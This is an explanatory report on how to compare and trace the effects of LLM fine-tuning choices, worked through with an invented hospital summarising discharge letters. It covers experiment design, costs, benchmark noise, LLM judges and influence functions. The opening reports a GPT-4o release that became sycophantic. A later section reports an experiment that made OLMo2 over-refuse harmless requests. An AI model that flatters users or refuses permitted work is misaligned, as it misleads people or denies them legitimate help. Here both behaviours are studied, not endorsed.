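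OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its final recipe only by the scores it had been trying to raise.

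OpenAI has not published scores for models with and without each change, so the case does not prove an interaction. The company first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in an announcement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later it revised its explanation, describing several changes acting together. Even with the weights, the training data and every earlier version of the model, OpenAI could offer only a tentative account of the cause.

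### What large controlled experiments found

Researchers can identify what caused a gain when they train enough models under the same conditions. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models. They started from 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and used ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and traditional language tasks. For the main comparison, they took 1,000 random examples from each dataset so that larger datasets would not have an advantage. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and reported results mainly for ten of the base models, because the evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

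Some effects recurred across many base models. Two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, improved most models on many tasks. The mathematics datasets helped particularly with mathematics. Magicoder, a programming dataset, helped with programming and with a wider range of other tasks than the mathematics datasets did. FLAN, a collection of traditional language tasks, made models worse at most things. These effects are unlikely to come from one lucky seed, so they are among the more trustworthy findings about training data.

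The carefully curated LIMA dataset did not produce substantial gains over Alpaca and UltraChat. Similarly, the Greek team saw no benefit from selecting its training examples, though neither result shows that selection never helps.

Other effects depended on the base model. Some models improved with almost every dataset, while others hardly improved at all. Models from the same family responded similarly, even when developers had trained them further in different languages. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. So the hospital could find that a mixture of discharge letters and general instructions works well on a Llama model and badly on a Qwen model. In the study of Bangladeshi law, the same training examples helped some models and harmed others.

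Harada and colleagues also looked for a property of the training data that would predict its effect, and the best predictor was perplexity, which is higher when the base model assigns a text lower probability. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains, and perplexity predicted gains better than similarity of topic between the training data and the test. A hospital could calculate perplexity before training a model. But the study compared only ten datasets, which also differed in style, difficulty and source, so one of those differences could explain the gains. To test whether perplexity causes the gains, researchers would have to rewrite the same examples with higher and lower perplexity and train a model on each version.

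The LoRA studies also succeeded at attribution. The researchers varied the learning rate for every method and showed that it caused much of the difference that others had credited to the methods. Mao and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting model by keeping the answers, the rewards and the initial LoRA matrices the same. Both designs work because the researchers decided in advance what to vary and what to hold fixed. A team usually cannot reconstruct such a comparison from the models it happened to train along the way.

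No general theory yet lets the hospital predict the result for its own letters. Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, write that findings about data processing usually hold only case by case. They propose training models on artificial sequences with exactly known statistical properties, so that researchers can change one property at a time. Their demonstration used a small GPT-2 model, and they checked its match with real text only qualitatively. For now, the hospital can use published experiments to decide which recipes to try, but it has to compare the recipes on its own base model.

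## Why is comparing fine-tuning choices slow and costly?

A single training run is a noisy measurement, so a hospital that compares recipes on its own base model has to pay for most of them several times over. The bill is roughly:

recipes × seeds × (training + writing test summaries + grading them)

Suppose the hospital's team has six choices to make, each with two options. It must decide whether to keep or remove near-duplicate letters, whether to use old or newly written target summaries, and whether to use a short or a detailed instruction. It must also decide whether to raise the learning rate, whether to raise the LoRA rank, and whether to add general instruction examples to the letters. Each choice doubles the number of possible recipes, so six choices give 2⁶ = 64.

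### How many runs six choices need

The most thorough plan is to train all 64 recipes with 11 seeds each, which takes 704 runs. By the Greek team's formula and noise figure of 4.4 points, 11 seeds per recipe are enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between any two recipes.

Teams more often start from their current recipe and change one thing at a time. That takes 77 runs, 11 for each of seven recipes. It is inefficient because the team judges each change by comparing 11 runs of the changed recipe with 11 of the current one, without using the other 55.

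In 1946 the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published experimental designs that use every run in every comparison. The table applies their 12-run design to the hospital's six choices, with a filled circle for the new option and an empty circle for the old one.

| Run | Duplicates | Targets | Learning rate | Rank | Instruction | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
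| 2 | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● |
| 3 | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● |
| 4 | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| 5 | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ● |
| 6 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ● |
| 7 | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
| 8 | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |
| 9 | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| 10 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| 11 | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| 12 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

The team then "folds over" the design by training 12 more recipes, each of which takes one of the first 12 and switches every choice to its other option. It trains each of the 24 recipes once. Twelve recipes remove the near-duplicates and twelve keep them. Within each group of twelve, every other choice has its old option six times and its new option six times, so the average effects of those choices cancel when the team subtracts one group's average score from the other's. The team can use the same 24 scores to estimate the effect of each of the other five choices.

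The difference between the averages of two groups of 12 runs has a standard error of σ√(2/12), or 1.8 points if σ is 4.4. The smallest effect the team can reliably detect is 3.24 times the standard error, or 5.8 points. With the 77-run plan, it is 6.1 points, so the 24-run plan is slightly more precise and needs less than a third as many runs.

### What the cheapest design can miss

The 24-run design averages each choice's effect over the settings of the other choices. In the earlier example, the team would estimate the benefit of cleaning the data at about 4.5 points and would not learn that it was 2 points at one learning rate and 7 at the other.

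Folding over at least keeps such interactions from distorting the six averages. Reversing every option reverses the effect of each single choice but leaves the joint effect of any pair unchanged, so the joint effects of pairs cancel in the averages. Interactions among three choices do not cancel, so the team has to assume they are small. Six choices form 15 pairs, but the 24 scores contain at most 11 independent comparisons that bear on pairs, so the team cannot estimate every pair's interaction, though it may get a hint if one is very large.

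Because every comparison uses every run, one bad run also distorts more results. A run that fails and scores 30 points too low shifts all six estimates by 2.5 points. If none of the six changes matters, testing each with a 5% risk of a false alarm gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The best combination may not be among the 24 recipes, in which case the team has to train it before relying on it.

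A team that expects many interactions could train all 64 recipes once each. That takes fewer runs than changing one choice at a time with 11 seeds, and it can detect average effects of 3.6 points. It also estimates the interaction between every pair of choices, but it can reliably detect only interactions of about 7 points or more.

### What the runs cost

Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights, and a letter and its summary together take up 4,000 tokens. Three passes through 5,000 letters come to 60 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token (somewhat fewer with LoRA), so one run needs roughly 6 × 8 billion × 60 million, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸, operations. An H100, a graphics processor that many companies rent out, can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would finish the run in about two hours. Loading the model and writing summaries of 300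 test letters might add 15 minutes.

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised price to rent an H100 in mid-October was $3.53 an hour. An index of completed rentals was lower, at $2.74, but it gives more weight to large customers, so a hospital would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, gives a rough guide to the price of an LLM judge. By mid-2026, a model that could correctly answer 75% of the questions in a PhD-level science test cost $0.0004 per question. The table below uses this as the price of one verdict and assumes 20 verdicts per summary. A judge that has to read a long letter each time would cost more. The last column assumes that doctors check every summary themselves and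 spend five minutes on each.

| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours | GPU rental | Summaries | LLM judge | Doctors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 recipes, 11 seeds | 704 | 1,584 | $5,592 | 211,200 | $1,690 | 17,600 |
| One change at a time, 11 seeds | 77 | 173 | $612 | 23,100 | $185 | 1,925 |
| All 64 recipes, one seed | 64 | 144 | $508 | 19,200 | $154 | 1,600 |
| Folded Plackett–Burman | 24 | 54 | $191 | 7,200 | $58 | 600 |

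For a model of this size, having doctors check the summaries costs far more than computing. If a doctor's time costs $100 an hour, checking every summary costs $60,000 for the 24-run plan, about 300 times the GPU rental, and $1.76 million for the 704-run plan.

Training can still be slow. The invented hospital wants to keep its patient records in the building, so it may have to do all its training on one workstation. Even if that workstation were as fast as an H100, 704 runs would take 66 days and 24 runs just over two. Larger models also cost more to train. One with 70 billion weights needs nearly nine times as much computation, so the 704 runs would cost about $49,000.

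Testing can also use a lot of computing. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used 94,000 H100-hours to evaluate 465 models for *Signal and Noise*, a study of which benchmarks help developers choose between training datasets. At $3.53 an hour, that would cost about $332,000. Training the 20 models they made for one part of the study took 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $81,000 at the same rate.

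The hospital's largest expense may come after it has chosen a recipe. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find no dangerous omissions to show that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000. At five minutes per summary, checking takes 2,500 hours and costs $250,000 at $100 an hour. Five doctors who can each spare four hours a week would need 125 weeks, and better base models will almost certainly come out before they finish.

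### How much falling prices help

An LLM judge used to be a major expense in a large comparison but is now a minor one. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. One score that cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model released in January 2025 cost $0.0004 in mid-2026. At $0.30 per verdict, judging the 704-run plan would have cost $1.27 million instead of $1,690.

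These figures come from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, so the price of reliably judging medical summaries may have fallen at a different rate. Roodman and Bye also warn against treating the figures as exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. A team that always switches to the newest judge may therefore save nothing, and its new scores will not be comparable with its old ones.

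Training does not necessarily get cheaper when answers do. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026. These price changes also do not make a doctor any faster at checking a summary against a letter, so expert review makes up more of the bill as the rest of the comparison gets cheaper.

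### When a small experiment predicts a large one

The hospital's problem is worse for developers of base models, because one training run can take months. They usually train small models on each candidate dataset, then train the large model on the dataset that gave the best results. Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied which benchmarks make this shortcut reliable.

The study used DataDecide, an existing set of models trained on 25 collections of text, with sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion weights. The 25 collections form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of these pairs that a benchmark ranks the same way on small models as on the largest ones, and random guessing would get 50%.

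Heineman and colleagues thought that a benchmark would predict well if differences between models were large compared with random variation in the scores. They defined:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / average of those scores

The "last few scores" come from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Suppose 25 models score between 40 and 50 on a test, with an average of 45. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If the scores of each model's last five checkpoints typically have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.9/45, or 0.02. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.22/0.02, or 11.

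The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy much better than signal or noise alone, neither of which was a good predictor. The ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy and accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks (R² = 0.626), though a table in the paper's appendix gives 57%. Noise also helped predict the error in extrapolating from small models to the score of a model with 13 billion weights, but less strongly (R² = 0.426).

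One weakness of the measure is that signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one very bad dataset can raise it without making the good datasets easier to tell apart. Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 alternatives, and one of them, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average, predicted almost as well.

They also found that changing how the same questions were scored often helped more than changing the benchmark. Accuracy changes only when a model's answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length, so it registers small improvements even when the model still gets the question wrong. The table shows how well models with 150 million weights predicted the ranking at 1 billion weights on six benchmarks.

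| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Correct decisions | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 64.6 | 93.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 89.0% | 35.9 | 92.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 68.7% | 41.9 | 65.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 3.5 | 60.3% | 29.5 | 86.7% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 1.5 | 47.7% | 64.8 | 62.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |

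Choosing between datasets by small models' accuracy on medical exam questions was only a little better than a coin toss, but choosing by their bits per byte on the same questions was right 87% of the time. Across all the benchmarks, switching from accuracy to bits per byte improved decisions in 90% of cases. CommonsenseQA and BoolQ show that a high ratio does not guarantee good decisions.

A hospital can calculate bits per byte from the summaries its doctors wrote, without generating or grading new ones. But supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make such summaries more probable, so a model scores better by imitating the doctors, including their omissions. The team can use the measure to help discard poor recipes, but not to show that a recipe is safe.

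### Using fewer questions and checkpoints

A shorter test is sometimes better than a longer one. Heineman and colleagues found that 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. On some benchmarks, adding questions began to help less after about 1,000. A set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model gave noisier scores than 300 questions from ARC Easy.

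Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios also raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so a low ratio may indicate faulty questions.

Keeping only high-signal items is risky for the hospital. If every recipe leaves out a blood thinner in one letter out of 300, the item "lists the blood thinner" has a low signal because it hardly separates the recipes, and the team would delete the most important item on the list. The team can shorten the test it uses to rank recipes, but it needs a separate, complete test for safety.

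A developer can also use the last checkpoints of a single training run to find the noisiest benchmarks, without training a second model. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, this only ranks the benchmarks by noise. The Greek team's formula requires the actual spread between training runs, so the hospital still has to train several models to measure it.

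Averaging the last few checkpoints' scores for each model, small and large, modestly raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

All of this concerns the original training of base models. The evidence from fine-tuning gives less support for using small models as stand-ins. In the study of Bangladeshi law, the same fine-tuning helped the smallest Qwen model and harmed the largest. A team that tried its recipe on the small model first would have gone on to harm the larger one. The best learning rate can also change with model size. The hospital can use a small model to find errors in its training code, but it should compare recipes on the model it intends to use, especially since a run costs only about $8.

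*Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) keeps the same training method but retrains on much smaller datasets. This gives an upper bound on one model's error, but the method applies to squared error and doesn't compare recipes.

### Stopping weak recipes early

A team can also save computation by abandoning recipes that start badly. Suppose it trains 16 recipes for 75 of their 300 steps, continues the best eight to step 150, and finishes only the best four. This takes 2,400 steps in total, instead of the 4,800 needed to finish all 16.

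Stopping runs early is risky because early rankings can be wrong. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually during training, and one that starts with a high rate may look poor halfway through and catch up as the rate falls. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing each model's scores over several checkpoints made early rankings more reliable at almost every stage. Early stopping also works poorly with a Plackett–Burman design, because the effects of the other choices no longer cancel if the team drops some of the 24 runs.

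### Checking an LLM judge against doctors

The doctors' time is the most valuable thing to save. One method is to have an LLM judge grade a large number of summaries, have doctors grade a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge:

corrected score = judge's score on all summaries + (doctors' score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge grades 3,000 summaries and doctors grade 300 of them. On those 300, doctors accept 84% and the judge accepts 87%, so the team lowers the judge's overall score by 3 points. If the doctors and the judge disagree on only 5% of the summaries, the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error would be 2.1 points using the doctors' 300 grades alone, and doctors would have to grade more than twice as many summaries to match the corrected score's precision.

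The saving disappears if the judge is less accurate. If it accepts 91% of the sample and disagrees with the doctors on 15% of the summaries, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is no better than the team would get from the doctors' ratings alone. Since physicians often disagree with each other, a hospital should not assume a disagreement rate of 5% without testing for it. The team also needs a separate sample for each recipe, because the judge may more readily accept summaries in one recipe's style. Each sample of 300 takes the doctors 25 hours. Because LLM judges miss most omissions, the sample also has to be large enough for the doctors to find those themselves.

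### A plan for a small team

A small team can afford a sound comparison if it uses plenty of computing but little of doctors' time. Before training, it should decide how large an improvement would justify changing the recipe, and set aside letters that nobody will look at until the end. The table shows the cost of one possible plan, under the same assumptions as before.

| Stage | New runs | GPU-hours | Doctors' hours |
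|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the noise | 10 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Screen six choices | 24 | 54 | 0 |
| Repeat the finalists | 23 | 51.75 | 0 |
| Compare two models blind | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Check the chosen model for rare errors | 0 | 0 | 250 |

The team first trains its current recipe ten times with different seeds, which gives a usable estimate of σ. Doctors grade 300 of the resulting summaries, and the team compares their grades with the LLM judge's grades and with simpler measures, such as the number of medicines listed. The team then screens with whichever measure agrees well with the doctors and varies little between seeds.

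The team next does the 24 runs of the folded Plackett–Burman design. If two choices both seem to matter, it can train all four combinations of them to look for an interaction. It then picks two promising recipes, trains each 11 times, and runs the current recipe once more to bring its total to 11. These repeats guard against a false alarm in the screening stage, provided the team scores them on letters it hasn't used before. If σ turns out to be 1 point instead of 4.4, three runs of each recipe are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

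Doctors return only for the last two stages. They compare one model from each of the two best recipes on 300 new letters, without knowing which model wrote which summary. Then they check 3,000 summaries from the model they prefer. If they find no dangerous omissions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such omissions is 1 in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how many letters the hospital sends and whether a doctor reads each summary before it goes out.

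The whole plan takes 57 runs, about $450 of GPU rental and 325 hours of doctors' time. Five doctors each working four hours a week would need about four months.

Sometimes the noise will be too high for the screening stage to show which option is better. With a σ of 4.4 points, reliably detecting a 3-point effect takes 46 runs per side. The team could repeat the 24-run design four times with new seeds, which would take nine days on one processor and cost about $760. For effects much smaller than 3 points, it makes more sense to pick the option that is cheaper or easier to check.

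## Can a change be traced to its cause without retraining?

The invented hospital's plan for comparing recipes takes 57 training runs. Two kinds of method may help explain a change using models that a team already has. Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Interpretability tools search the model's internal calculations for patterns that people can understand, including ones that changed during fine-tuning.

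Suppose the fine-tuned model leaves apixaban, a blood thinner, out of a summary. Data attribution might identify the training letters that caused the omission. Examining the model's internals might show that it now responds less strongly to drug names. If such findings were reliable, the team could correct its data without training dozens of models.

### The effect of removing one letter

The leave-one-out effect of a training letter is the change in the model's behaviour when the team removes that letter and its summary, then trains again. Researchers usually measure the change on one chosen text, called the query. They use the query's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so an improbable text has a high loss. For a letter z and a query q:

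leave-one-out effect = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training on everything

A positive effect means that training on z made q more probable. This helped if q is a good summary, but if q is the summary that omits apixaban, z may be one cause of the omission.

With 5,000 letters, measuring each letter's effect directly would take 5,000 more training runs, or several times that if the team repeated each run with different seeds. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the same effects from a single trained model.

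### How the influence formula works

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) sets out the reasoning, which assumes that training has minimized the average loss over all n letters. The gradient for a letter lists how steeply the loss on that letter rises as each weight increases. At the minimum, these gradients average to zero.

Now suppose letter z counts slightly more than the others, because we add ε times its loss to the average. This adds εg_z to the average gradient, where g_z is the gradient for z, so the old weights are no longer at the minimum. Moving the weights by a small step Δ changes the average gradient by HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how much each slope changes as each weight moves. The weights are at the new minimum when the two changes cancel:

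HΔ + εg_z = 0

Δ = −εH⁻¹g_z

Each letter makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by (1/n)H⁻¹g_z. Multiplying that movement by g_q, the gradient for the query, gives the estimated change in the query's loss:

estimated effect = (1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The last term, g_z, describes how the loss on this letter depends on each weight. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the average loss, since removing one letter hardly moves the weights where that loss curves steeply but can move them a long way where it is nearly flat. Finally, g_q converts the movement into an effect on the query. The effect is zero if the query's loss does not depend on the weights that moved.

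Suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its prediction, and its training values are 2, 4, 4 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, the formula divides that value's gradient (4 − 6 = −2) by the curvature (1) and the number of training values (4). This moves the weight by −0.5, to 3.5. Retraining without the 6 would give 3.33, the average of the remaining values. The estimated change is therefore 25% too small, but with 5,000 training values it would be only 0.02% too small.

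Language models do not fully meet the formula's assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ meaningless or misleading. Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which never has downward curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, so the formula uses (G + λI)⁻¹. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that these changes also alter what the formula estimates, so the result is no longer exactly the leave-one-out effect.

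### Shrinking the calculation

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. LoRA trains 65,536 weights in one layer, so their Hessian has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes. The Hessian for all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which nobody can store. The table lists the main ways to avoid storing the full Hessian.

| Method | How it handles curvature |
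|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, GradSim | Ignores it and compares the two gradients directly |
| LiSSA | Approximates H⁻¹g in many small steps, often thousands |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices |
| TRAK, LoGRA, TrackStar | Shortens every gradient by random projection, then estimates curvature from the short versions |

The exact curvature matrix for one full layer with 4,096 rows and columns has about 281 trillion entries, while K-FAC's two matrices have 34 million in total. But K-FAC ignores any curvature that links one layer to another.

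Storing the gradients of all the training examples is another obstacle for large developers. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced the space needed about 20-fold on a 7-billion-weight model by compressing each shortened gradient again, with a small loss of quality. For a 70-billion-weight model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the best version of their method stored about 1.4 terabytes. At that rate, the hospital's 5,000 letters would need less than 2 gigabytes. A small team can therefore calculate influence scores, and the accuracy of those scores matters more than the storage they require.

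### How well the estimates match retraining

In an unusually direct check, Li, Le and colleagues chose 50 of 1,024 Wikipedia passages at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT2-small (124 million weights) once on all the passages and once with each chosen passage left out, which took 2,550 training runs (50 × 51). They averaged over 50 seeds because removing one passage in a thousand has a tiny effect that run-to-run noise can easily hide.

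For each of 487 queries, they compared the order of the 50 measured effects with the order of the estimates. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for LoGRA. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means the estimates put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Noise that remained after 50 seeds may account for some of the errors.

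At about $8 a run, the same check would cost the hospital about $20,000 and cover 1% of its letters. The 24-run comparison of six choices costs $191.

Influence scores did better on groups of passages. Li, Le and colleagues also trained GPT2-small on all 232,585 passages in the collection, then again without the 1% that their method ranked as most helpful for a query. Perplexity rose by an average of 2.87 over ten queries, meaning the queries became less probable. Removing the 1% ranked as most harmful lowered perplexity by 0.68. Both removals shortened training by the same amount, so the difference must come from which passages were removed.

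### Repeated facts

Hospital letters describe the same treatments repeatedly, which makes data attribution harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the output of a made-up programming function. The model could have learned these facts only from documents the team wrote, so the team knew which documents an attribution method should find.

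When one document taught each fact, TRAK ranked it first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC found 45%. After documents that resembled the question but did not contain the answer were added, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, found nearly all the right documents throughout. The invented names made the keyword search easy, but the attribution methods still missed evidence that was plainly in the text.

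Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. With the usual loss, the gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. After successful training, a model might give "apixaban" a probability of 0.99, so the factor is 0.01. A filler word with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5 and, other things being equal, counts 50 times as much. The drug name therefore contributes little to the average over the whole document.

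Removing this factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. Older tests of influence functions may therefore underrate the method, though a hospital would have to use a version with these corrections. On a harder task, where the invented rules depended on an object's properties, the best attribution method found only 55% of the correct documents, while keyword search found all of them.

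### Relevant text and influential text

Keyword search looks for text about the same subject as the query, which may not be the text that shaped the model. To test this, Yu and colleagues used an existing collection of 1.56 million training examples that lists the examples stating each fact. They chose 50 facts that a small model, mT5, had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples (0.7%) that it ranked highest for those facts, then retrained the model, using eight seeds for the attribution methods and three for the other removals.

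| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC's choice, corrected version | 46 points |
| TRAK's choice, corrected version | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, original version | 30 points |
| Keyword search's choice | 15 points |
| Every example listed as stating the facts | 9 points |
| TRAK's choice, original version | 8 points |

Removing every example that stated the facts had little effect. The corrected attribution methods found examples whose removal had a much larger effect, and most of these did not state the facts. Some of them seem to have taught the model how to answer a whole type of question, because removing the examples corrected EK-FAC selected also lowered performance on other facts of the same types by about 14 points.

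Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained GPT-2-style models with and without certain grammatical patterns and facts. They examined only the test items that a model got right after full training but wrong after training without the relevant sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", 30% did, although keyword search found the pattern every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

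Many apparent misses were related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts such as the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names (France or Paris). Deleting the sentences that linked the names only reduced accuracy on those facts from 20.5% to 17.3%, so much of the learning must have come from somewhere else. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

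These experiments show that attributions are hard to check by reading the training examples. If the method identifies a letter that never mentions apixaban as the cause, a doctor can't tell from the letter whether the method has failed or has found an indirect cause. A letter that looks relevant may not be the cause either. Li, Le and colleagues compared LoGRA with a method that picks training examples whose internal representations resemble the query's. An LLM judge rated that method's choices as more relevant than LoGRA's, but one more training step on them raised the query's probability only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's choices.

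### When the behaviour is a habit

Influence scores have a weaker record with general habits, such as leaving out medicines, than with single facts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models of between 1 and 7 billion weights decline to answer questions that have no answer. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it.

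The team then retrained each model after deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes opposite to those predicted. Changing the weight by other amounts produced no consistent pattern. Replacing the examples' answers worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when the new answers encouraged a reply. Both effects were larger than when the team rewrote random examples.

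A second experiment measured how the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model refused harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a test where a higher score means a safer model. The model scored 0.841 after training on the unchanged data.

| Change to the chosen examples | Ranked most helpful | Ranked most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
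| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples slightly lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones slightly raised it, the opposite of what should have happened. Each result is a single score, so differences this small may be due to chance. But in the bottom row, rewriting the examples ranked most helpful lowered the score far more than rewriting random ones, so the top-ranked examples were ones where the content of the answer matters.

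For a hospital, this suggests correcting a suspect summary instead of deleting the letter. But corrections can go too far. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals made OLMo2 refuse too much, which cut its score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 0.516 to 0.252. A hospital that added every minor drug to its target summaries might likewise get summaries too long for family doctors to use.

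This result may differ from the experiment on 50 facts because thousands of examples can teach a habit, so deleting a few leaves plenty of others. Influence functions also predict changes in the probability of particular texts, whereas Luo and colleagues counted what the models did. The hospital likewise cares about omissions in finished summaries, and a count of omissions has no gradient to put into the formula.

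The closest substitute is a pair of summaries, one correct and the other identical except that it omits apixaban. Subtracting the influence on the second summary from the influence on the first removes most of what they share, such as the style and the diagnosis. Sindlinger and colleagues used such pairs and found them essential for two of their four grammatical patterns.

### Why one letter's score cannot evaluate a cleaning rule

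The hospital wants to know whether to remove near-duplicates, which could mean removing 1,000 of its 5,000 letters. Adding up the influence scores of those letters can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing them all.

Suppose 100 nearly identical letters train the model to keep apixaban in the summary. Removing any one changes almost nothing because the other 99 remain, so each letter has a score close to zero. The 100 scores may also add up to something close to zero, even though removing all the letters could leave the model with no example of the drug.

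Even without duplicates, the formula assumes a tiny change to the data. In the one-weight model that predicts an average, removing 1,000 of 5,000 values moves the weight by 1.25 times the sum of the individual estimates. This error comes entirely from the size of the group, because the model meets every other assumption of the formula. In a language model, a large removal can also change the curvature, which makes the error harder to predict.

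Removing letters also shortens training unless the team adds passes, which the scores don't account for. Other cleaning rules, such as correcting spelling or expanding acronyms, slightly alter thousands of letters without removing any. A score for the effect of deleting a letter doesn't measure the effect of editing it. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of their rewritten examples, the scores of those originally ranked as harmful changed sign.

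Influence scores also can't evaluate choices that don't concern the data. The formula treats the base model, the learning rate and the LoRA rank as fixed, so it can't estimate the effect of changing them. An ablation can test all six choices in the hospital's 24-run comparison in the same way, but influence scores can't assess two of them, the learning rate and the rank.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

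As a model reads a letter, each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations. A team with access to the weights can give the same letter to the base model and the fine-tuned model and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δa = activations after fine-tuning − activations before

If the average difference is large when the letter mentions a stopped drug and small otherwise, fine-tuning has changed how the model processes stopped drugs. The comparison requires no further training, but it requires the weights of both models, so a customer of a closed fine-tuning service cannot make it.

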